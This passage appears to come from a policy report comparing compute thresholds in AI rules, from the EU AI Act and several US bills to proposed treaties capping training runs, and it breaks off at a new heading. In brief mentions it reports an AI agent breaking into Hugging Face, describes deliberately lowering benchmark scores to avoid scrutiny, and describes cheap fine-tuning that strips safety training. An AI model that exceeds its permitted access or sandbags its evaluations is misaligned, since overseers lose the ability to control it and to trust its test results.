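Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else has trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself, so the Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

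Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B. The limit is a third of the model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^25, so the company does not become a provider. Now suppose it uses the same amount to modify another model with systemic risk, whose developer has kept the total secret and published too little for an estimate. The limit is then 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company exceeds it and must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic risk, only because the developer did not disclose the total.

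The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use this much computation, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It reasons that a modification on this scale changes a model in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. That may be true, but a much smaller modification can also be dangerous. A company could fine-tune a model to ignore its safety training with a tiny fraction of the original computation, and the rule of thumb would not make the company a provider.

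### What signing the Code of Practice gains a company

The Act describes duties, such as assessing risks, in general terms and leaves the detail to other documents, mainly the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies and other groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk, though others may adopt it. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

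Companies that sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but the European Commission will mainly check whether they follow the Code. Other companies must explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission may also reduce a signatory's fine in light of what the company has done under the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter's subjects.

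Even a provider that signs the whole Code is not legally presumed to have complied. Providers will get that presumption only by following harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards. The Code is a substitute until those standards exist.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Any provider may sign, so the Code does not directly shut out newcomers. But it may suit established companies better, because they already have safety teams whose procedures resemble those in the Code.

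### The dispute over the number and the lobbying of 2023

The first draft of the Act, in 2021, did not contain the threshold, as the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs*. They credit the European Parliament with adding it in March 2024. Parliament approved the final text that month, but negotiators had already reached a political agreement in December 2023.

In the weeks before that agreement, it was uncertain whether the law would impose binding duties on general-purpose models. Parliament wanted binding duties, but in a joint paper circulated in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties, and argued for regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Two European start-ups, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied for lighter rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric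 O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The companies and their governments argued that strict rules would hold back European developers as they tried to catch up with American ones.

They got part of what they wanted. The final Act has binding duties, but the demanding ones apply only to models with systemic risk, and providers can use codes of practice to show that they comply. The episode complicates the charge of capture. The start-ups warned that regulation would protect the market leaders, yet they had influence with national governments that most small companies lack. A rule written to suit them could also have been a form of capture, favoring national champions instead of the largest firms.

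Supporters of compute thresholds, such as Heim in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), reply that a threshold set at the right level already spares start-ups and academic researchers, who can rarely afford to reach it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* said in December 2024 that only "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk. The argument is convincing for universities and small firms but weaker for a well-funded challenger like Mistral. Heim also acknowledges that less wealthy developers may reach a threshold as the price of computation falls.

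Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that European and American lawmakers chose different thresholds without explaining either. The Commission says a threshold is needed because nobody yet understands the abilities of models above it well enough, but this does not explain why the line is at 10^25 rather than 3 × 10^24 or 10^26. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also fear that developers will release worse models by stopping training just below the line. Heim is less worried about such avoidance because training with less compute generally produces a less capable, and so less risky, model.

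Article 51 directs the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, using delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what could justify a change. Heim considers the reference to hardware misplaced, because better chips make 10^25 operations cheaper without changing what a model can learn from them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. At that level, a model like Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered automatically.

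As of July 27, 2026, after the package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the official text still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce providers' duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. The maximum fine can be a larger share of a small company's turnover, because €15 million is the higher figure for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory have to pay 30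 percent of it, although the Commission may set a much lower fine.

The Commission has signaled that it will start gently. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers where these are not enough. According to Soares, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president asking it to use its new powers early and actively. An association of small technology companies complained of Europe's "silence" after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Commission also faces pressure in the other direction, as President Trump had threatened the EU over a fine against Google under a different law.

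In late August, the Commission sent companies requests for information about their safety and security measures. By October 11, it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law or has a model above 10^25 FLOP. But 30 is many more than the "handful" of December 2024, and if most of these companies do have such models, the threshold no longer covers only the few leading companies.

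## American bills of 2023 and 2024 with permits and self-certified exemptions

The European Union lets a company train and release a powerful model without prior approval. Several American proposals of 2023 and 2024 would have gone further by requiring a permit or letting officials block a release. Two of the bills also exempted harmless models, based largely on the developer's own declarations. None of the proposals became law, but their texts show in detail how an exemption from a strict rule might work.

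### A call for licenses and a duty to report

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a license from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. Altman said that an amount of computation would be the easiest threshold to define, but he preferred a list of abilities, which would be more accurate though harder to write. He also wanted the rules to leave start-ups and open-source projects alone. OpenAI would have needed a license, though as the market leader it was better placed than most to get one. In September 2023, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, included licensing in a short legislative framework.

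President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued that October, required much less, since companies had to report to the government but did not need its approval. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report the training, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, though even that would almost certainly have missed a tool as small as MegaSyn. Owners of computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second also had to report them.

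In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make these reports regular. In a comment listed on its page *Model Legislation* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. The advice was sound, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and he could not have revoked a statute.

Gladstone AI, a small consultancy that the State Department had hired to study the risks of advanced AI, proposed a much stricter approach. Its action plan of March 2024 called for outlawing training above a set amount of computation. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center for AI Policy praised Gladstone's work without endorsing every suggestion. The center's own bill, which was already drafted, matched one part of the plan but relied mainly on permits.

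### Tiers and permits in the Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the full text on April 9, 2024. It was model legislation, which an outside group writes in the hope that a member of Congress will introduce it. The bill would have set up a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems by how much concern they raised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *RTFB*, went through the text section by section and described the following levels:

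| Level of concern | Systems covered | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those that used less than 10^24 FLOP in their final training run | None |
| Medium | Those that used 10^24 FLOP or more and met no higher criterion | Registration before training and monthly tests |
| High | Those with an ability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier of AI development | Permits |
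| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Special conditions for release, due within 30 months |

The threshold of 10^24 was a tenth of the European one and a hundredth of the one in Biden's order. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run of that size costs about $700,000 in chip rental, which a modest start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. But crossing the threshold had fairly mild consequences. The developer had to register who was training the model, where, for what purpose, and the maximum computation the training would use. It then had to test the model every month, and stop training and report to the agency if the model scored 80 percent on any specified benchmark. This roughly follows Heim and Koessler's advice on how to use a crude measure such as computation.

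A high-concern system needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights and release. Each permit was narrow. For example, a hardware permit covered one collection of machines, and a release permit covered one final version of a model for a particular set of users. A developer that substantially changed any of these had to apply again.

A panel of three officials, chosen at random, would decide each application within 60 days with help from private technical experts. An applicant that lost could appeal within the agency and then go to court. If a company applied for the four permits one after another and every panel took the full 60 days, the company would wait 240 days. Mowshowitz doubted that the agency would have the capacity to meet even the 60-day limit, since the bill itself allowed for the possibility that it would not.

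The panels would score applications on factors including the applicant's plans for insurance and for reporting incidents, and its ability to forecast its model's capabilities. They would also consider the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation" and willingness to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's aims but worried that this last factor could shut out newcomers, or let officials refuse a permit to someone they disliked. The concern is reasonable, because a new company has no reputation and usually fewer resources, however safe its model is.

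The bill did try to keep industry from influencing the agency. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks, could not have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules make it harder for a company to win over an official, but they don't address scoring criteria that favor established companies even when an honest official applies them.

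### The two-page fast track

For systems that were plainly not dangerous, the bill provided a fast-track form of less than two pages. It gave examples of what should qualify:

- self-driving cars and navigation systems;
- recommendation engines, search engines and image generators;
- fraud detection;
- weather and economic forecasting;
- tools for finding mineral deposits.

Fast-track applicants would have paid no fee. Eligibility did not depend on company size, so a large company and a start-up with similar weather models would have had the same access to the fast track.

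In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, used this part of the bill to answer a critic, Neil Chilson. Green-Lowe called it misleading to claim that the bill broadly regulated weather models, because it explicitly exempted them. The exemption answers the charge of overreach for most specialized software.

The list is less convincing as a safety test, because it sorts systems by their intended use. A company could fine-tune a very capable general model to recommend films, and the model would keep its other abilities. Mowshowitz argued that eligibility should depend mostly on these underlying abilities, though he saw a case for exempting small fine-tuning jobs. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, raised the related concern that a powerful model trained for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, might learn a great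 deal about the world.

Knowingly making a false statement in an application was a felony under the bill, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to avoid scrutiny was only a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year, even though it was one of the most useful ways to cheat. The monthly scores decided whether a medium-concern model would need permits at all.

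### Whether the bill would have covered open-source developers

The main objection to the group's plans dates from 2023, before the tiers existed. When the Center for AI Policy (2023) announced its launch on the forum LessWrong, it proposed to license "frontier AI" and said this would not affect the vast majority of AI developers. A model counted as frontier AI if it met any of several criteria, including training on more than a trillion tokens or scoring over 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to law.

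Commenters pointed out that most of the recent open language models had trained on a trillion tokens or more. One searched the platform Hugging Face for "Llama-2", Meta's open-weight model, and found 3,276 models. As he understood the plan, the government would have to review each of them. Another noted that dozens of fine-tuned versions already scored above 70 percent on the exam and were not close to dangerous. A commenter called 1a3orn predicted that an agency with thousands of harmless applications would either scrutinize them all and become hated, or approve them without much thought, in which case the license would protect nobody.

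Thomas Larsen, who then led the group, defended the exam-score threshold. Llama 2 had scored 68.9 percent, and Larsen saw little point in regulating anything weaker, because anyone who wanted such a model could use Llama 2. He put the threshold just above that score because he thought someone might turn a more capable model into something dangerous. He also said that the agency would restrict fewer models than it had authority over, and that the fast track would clear harmless models that fell within the definition.

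The Center for AI Policy conceded other points. It dropped the token criterion, promised to exempt existing open-source models and said it would move to a tiered system in which the lower tiers carried only reporting requirements. It also reworded its claim to say that the plan would affect only a few companies "and people working with their models". A critic replied that these people were a large community, since the most popular version of Llama 2 alone had over 500,000 downloads.

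The 2024 bill partly addressed the objection. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula, just below the medium-concern threshold. But nine days after the group published its bill, Meta released a Llama 3 model of the same size trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The critics were right that popular open models would soon cross the threshold, although crossing it now meant registration and testing instead of a license.

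One commenter in the 2023 discussion thought this was unavoidable. If better algorithms halve the necessary computation every year, then after ten years 10^24 operations will achieve what once took 10^27. To remain safe, a threshold must therefore start low or fall over time, and either way it will affect most people who work on generative AI. On this view, the group was wrong to promise that its rules would affect almost nobody.

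The bill waived application fees for open-weight models in the high-concern tier and directed officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the risks, not to reject such models automatically. Green-Lowe cited both provisions as evidence that the bill was fair to open source. But to get a release permit, a developer was supposed to trace how people used its model, limit dangerous modifications and be able to shut the model down. Nobody can do these things once strangers have downloaded the weights. Mowshowitz concluded that a high-concern open model could not pass, and he approved of that result. His reading is more persuasive than Green-Lowe's, since a fee waiver does little for an applicant that cannot meet the criteria.

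### California's SB 1047 and the certificate under penalty of perjury

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill required developers of a "covered model" to take precautions before training, such as protecting the model from theft, preparing to shut it down completely and writing a safety plan. They did not need a permit. At first the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could be expected to perform about as well.

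It also contained an exemption that a developer could grant itself. A summary of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* describes it as authorizing the developer "to determine whether a covered model qualifies for a limited duty exemption". It worked as follows:

1. Before training, the developer considered whether the planned model might have a hazardous capability. This meant an ability to cause extreme harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon that could kill large numbers of people or carry out a cyberattack on infrastructure with at least $500 million in damage.
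2. The developer could claim the exemption only if it could "reasonably exclude" this possibility. It had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that others might make to the model after training.
3. It then sent a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, a certificate that explained its reasons, under penalty of perjury. The office did not have to approve the certificate.
4. If the developer later found that it had made an honest mistake, it had to report this within 30 days and stop operating the model until it met the bill's other duties.

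A developer could also qualify by showing that its model would be less capable than one that was already exempt or clearly harmless. Like the European rebuttal procedure, this would have helped companies whose models trailed the leaders. A company training the most capable model in the world could not have used it, because there would have been no more capable model to cite.

Opponents attacked the exemption as a trap. New abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly as models grow, so they argued that no developer could honestly rule out a hazardous capability before training. They found it especially unfair to expect the developer of an open-weight model to foresee what strangers would do with it. They also warned that a wrong prediction could send a programmer to prison for perjury.

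Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that the bill protected honest mistakes. He was right about the law, but a cautious lawyer might still have advised a small company not to sign a certificate. A large company could more easily pay for the tests and legal advice needed to support one.

The exemption was also weak on safety because it depended on a forecast by the company that stood to benefit, made before there was a model to test. The criminal penalty was the main safeguard against careless or dishonest forecasts, but it also made honest developers afraid to use the exemption. A milder penalty would have reduced that fear but weakened the safeguard.

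Between June and August 2024, while both sides lobbied, legislators removed the bill's exemption, replaced its perjury provision with civil penalties and dropped the planned Frontier Model Division. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

With the self-granted exemption gone, the bill used higher thresholds to spare smaller developers. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

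Because of its $100 million cost condition, the bill could have covered a less efficient company but not a more efficient one that used the same training compute. At Heim and Koessler's rental price and assumed efficiency, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model trained with exactly that much compute would not have been covered. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, the same compute would cost about $147 million, and the model would have been covered. As computing gets cheaper, developers could also train larger models without reaching $100 million.

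Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticized it for applying the same strict standards whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection identifies a weakness of compute thresholds, but it is not much of an argument against safety duties for large models, since a state could regulate dangerous small ones as well. The second is stronger, though a company that releases a general-purpose model often cannot know where its customers will use it.

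### A federal power to stop releases

In the final weeks of the 118th Congress, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with a budget of $50 million.

The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and were available to users in the United States. They also had to be general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber operations. The bill would therefore have excluded a small biological model that Biden's order covered.

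Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. The office would assess how much the model increased the danger of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, compared with what a person could do without it. It could then begin a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. The head of the office could forbid the release after finding that the developer had not reduced these risks enough.

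The developer would receive an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a further 90-day limit. Knowingly releasing a forbidden model could lead to ten years in prison, and other violations could lead to fines of up to $1 million a day.

This was closer to a veto than a permit system. The office could choose not to review a model, and although the bill penalized the release of a forbidden model, it did not plainly require developers to wait for a decision. The Secretary could have set timelines by regulation, which might have filled that gap. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's bill would have kept a high-concern model off the market until a panel approved it.

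S. 5616 had no self-certified exemption and none for small companies or open-source projects. It expressly treated open-source release as a form of deployment. Its sponsors wrote that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", and the threshold of 10^26 would have kept most of them out of scope. But the bill also counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer, who would have had to follow the office's testing standards and federal cybersecurity standards. Unlike SB 1047 and the European guidelines, it set no minimum for fine-tuning. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a very large open-weight model could apparently have taken on the same duties as the company that trained it.

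The requirements for data centers were lighter. An owner had to report only the location and ownership of facilities with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The bill counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision. That capacity corresponds to about 101,000 H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers but only about 51,000 with 8-bit numbers, so an owner could not have been sure which facilities to report. The ambiguity would have done little harm, because the report required so little information.

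The bill expired with that Congress on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after its introduction.

### Laws that require publication instead of permission

The law firm Metaverse Law notes that Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year to the day after his veto. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward it. It replaces SB 1047's cost condition with a revenue test. Companies whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have the most duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller companies above 10^26 operations must still publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents.

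New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), that version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It defined these as models trained with over 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The European Commission's way of counting computation can miss such distilled models.

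California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act differed most on what a developer could release. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) says that the New York version prohibited developers from deploying a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 53 has no such ban. Even the New York version would not have required a permit, because the developer would have judged the risk first and the state would have acted afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments modeled on California's law, including its $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

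New York's bill also exempted universities that do academic research. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, if a university transferred all its rights in a frontier model to someone else, the recipient would count as a large developer. A company therefore could not avoid the act by having a university train a model and then buying it.

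Other states have proposed similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. It lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws of California and New York. Training compute remains the most common way to decide which models are covered, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

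An exemption from these laws matters much less than an exemption from a permit requirement, but the revenue test still has some odd results. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could train one of the most capable models without having to publish a safety framework, while an established company that trained a weaker model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish one.

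## Proposals to forbid training above a fixed amount

California and New York let companies train models of any size, provided they publish how they handle the risks. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to forbid the largest training runs instead. They worry about artificial superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at every kind of mental work, because nobody yet knows how to make sure it would do what its makers intend. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

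### Four plans and their numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development by international agreement, and lists compute thresholds for four of them. The first is *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and several co-authors. The second is Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Its thresholds are in the appendixes. The third is the white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. The fourth, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets the lowest limits. It is written as a draft treaty and comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

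| Plan | Forbidden training | Forbidden speed | What needs permission, registration or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^19 FLOP/s | License from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Keep the Future Human | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^20 FLOP/s, for running a model | Registration from 10^25 FLOP; remote permission for clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No fixed cap; cites 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling | No fixed cap; cites 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster | License to continue after a chip has used up its quota |
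| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model | None | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP; monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who describe two of the other plans as stricter than they are. They list 10^25 FLOP as the white paper's strict limit, but the white paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, only mentions it as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and that would trigger closer scrutiny. They also say Aguirre would require a license at 10^25 FLOP, but his text asks developers to register their training runs in a government database.

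The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Training a model up to the highest cap would cost about $700 million at Heim and Koessler's rental price. Meta could have trained Llama 3.1 405B with a license under *A Narrow Path*, or after registering it under *Keep the Future Human*. But the draft treaty would have forbidden the training, which used 38 times as much computation as the treaty allows.

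In *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit would probably restrict developers more than the training limit. A cluster running continuously at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, and developers rarely train one model for that long. A cluster ten times faster would need less than four months. Aguirre applies his limit of 10^20 FLOP/s to running a finished model, so it would restrict how much work a model could do at once, even if it had been trained legally.

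The plans also count computation differently from the European Commission. Aguirre would include every calculation that could have affected the finished model, going back to the point where a person made a significant change. A distilled model's total would therefore include the training of its parent, which the Commission leaves out. This would keep developers from using distillation to get around a cap, but a developer who distills another company's model may not know that company's total. Scher and colleagues count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its count by training in 8 bits.

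### What the draft treaty forbids, and why

The treaty would create a technical body to apply the limits and an Executive Council to oversee it. At first, the council would have only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The rules for training would work as follows:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without telling the authorities.
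- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the country where the training takes place would have to report it in advance and provide all the code, all the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing, after checking that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.
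- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Anyone could keep using models that existed before the treaty, but could not train one further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues want the law to presume that unauthorized training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also want to restrict some research on AI methods, because better methods would let developers build more capable AI within the same limits.

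The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for each threshold. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to produce superintelligence. Scaling laws cannot be used to estimate the amount, because they predict a model's error rather than its practical abilities, and they assume that methods and data stay the same. The institute compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

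It therefore chose 10^24 FLOP, a little below the training compute of some strong 2025 models that it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). The margin also allows for methods to improve during the one or two years the institute expected a treaty to take. The institute admits that the number is a gamble, and Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses that need further study. They point out that arms treaties have often set limits below existing levels, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

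This is a reasonable way to choose a number if being wrong could mean extinction. But the only reason to prefer 10^24 to 10^25 under this method is that 10^24 is lower, and the same reasoning would support 10^23.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training applies to models already above the cap. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 of these, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to stop people from using such models but feasible to stop them from changing the models substantially. For Llama 3.1 405B, 10^23 FLOP is about 0.3 percent of the original training compute, enough to train it on roughly 41 billion more tokens. Under the European guidelines, a company could use about 130 times as much compute to modify the model before it became the provider of the modified version.

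The limit may still be too loose for its purpose. Heim and Koessler reported that work after pre-training can improve a model greatly with little computation, so an existing model could gain important abilities while its developer stayed within the law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that the effect of work after pre-training is uncertain.

Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP because models trained on that scale have so far seemed harmless, and because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. It would also let the technical body see whether developers were getting better results from the same computation despite the research ban. The threshold is a tenth of the amount at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A model with one billion parameters reaches it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A university group could thus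 need written approval from two governments for a training run that costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's price.

### How long 16 chips would take

The treaty would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues claim that 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic". With NVIDIA's 8-bit peak speed for the H100, the calculation is:

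10^22 ÷ (16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

The claim is therefore correct under those assumptions. Sixteen-bit training would take twice as long, and longer still at the 41 percent utilization used earlier for Llama 3.1 405B:

| Number format and utilization | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50 percent | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2.0 years |
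| 16-bit, 50 percent | 15 days | 146 days | 4.0 years |
| 16-bit, 41 percent | 18 days | 178 days | 4.9 years |

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025), and partly because 16 chips would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24, which is impractically long for training a model. The second reason does not hold for the limit of 10^23 on further training. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips and a copy of a large open-weight model could break that limit in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues say the number of chips might have to come down to eight, though that would only double the time.

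### Who could exceed the cap

Under the draft treaty, each country would promise not to train above the limits and not to let anyone in its territory do so. But the technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for anything else that its director-general considered safe. An excepted project could go above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the body would be expected to approve it unless there was a reason to refuse.

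These exceptions apply to activities, so a leading company would not receive a standing exemption. The American and Chinese vetoes would also make it hard for either country to get an exception for its national champion. But the treaty contains no test for what counts as safe, and a developer from a country outside the council would depend on two foreign governments for an exception. One of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for eventually lifting the restrictions is the creation of a single, globally monitored AI project, so the treaty could still lead to an approved laboratory.

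Keep the Future Human proposes a cap with no individual exceptions. Training beyond 10^27 FLOP would remain illegal until an international agreement raised the limit for everyone at once. The international agency could raise the limit if it judged this safe, for example because developers could prove mathematically that their systems were safe. It could also lower the limit to offset better algorithms. Before such an agreement existed, the United States would ask companies to pause and might lift the pause if other countries refused to join.

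Aguirre's exemptions apply below the cap and concern who pays for harm. The developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be liable for any damage it caused, even if the developer had not been careless. A company could return to the ordinary rules, under which it pays only if it is at fault, by satisfying an agency or an accredited auditor that its model was weak, narrow, unable to act much without people, or safe. It could also qualify with a credible estimate that its training compute and running speed were below a set threshold, at least ten times lower than the caps. A small developer could easily do this, and no official would have to judge whether its model was safe.

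*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes something closer to a permit system, in which chips would stop after a set number of operations until a regulator or treaty body renewed their license. Officials could base the decision on current risks, the owner's legal status or compliance with safety rules. An approved laboratory could keep renewing its license and train past any threshold. The white paper also proposes sorting chip buyers into classes with different quotas, much as the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries and data-center operators.

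*A Narrow Path* would require a license to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and would forbid training with more than 10^27. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would also require a license for modifications that make a model more capable, however little computation they use. This would cover powerful modifications that the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP could miss.

One proposal shows what a policy of approved laboratories might look like, though it sets no hard cap. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators might one day approve each of the largest training runs in advance. The United States and its allies could eventually combine these runs into a joint project with private companies, and countries without certified regulation could not import the best chips. Belfield argues that such a project could be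 safer and more legitimate than one led by a single company or country, but it would also concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it.

### How inspectors would find and watch the chips

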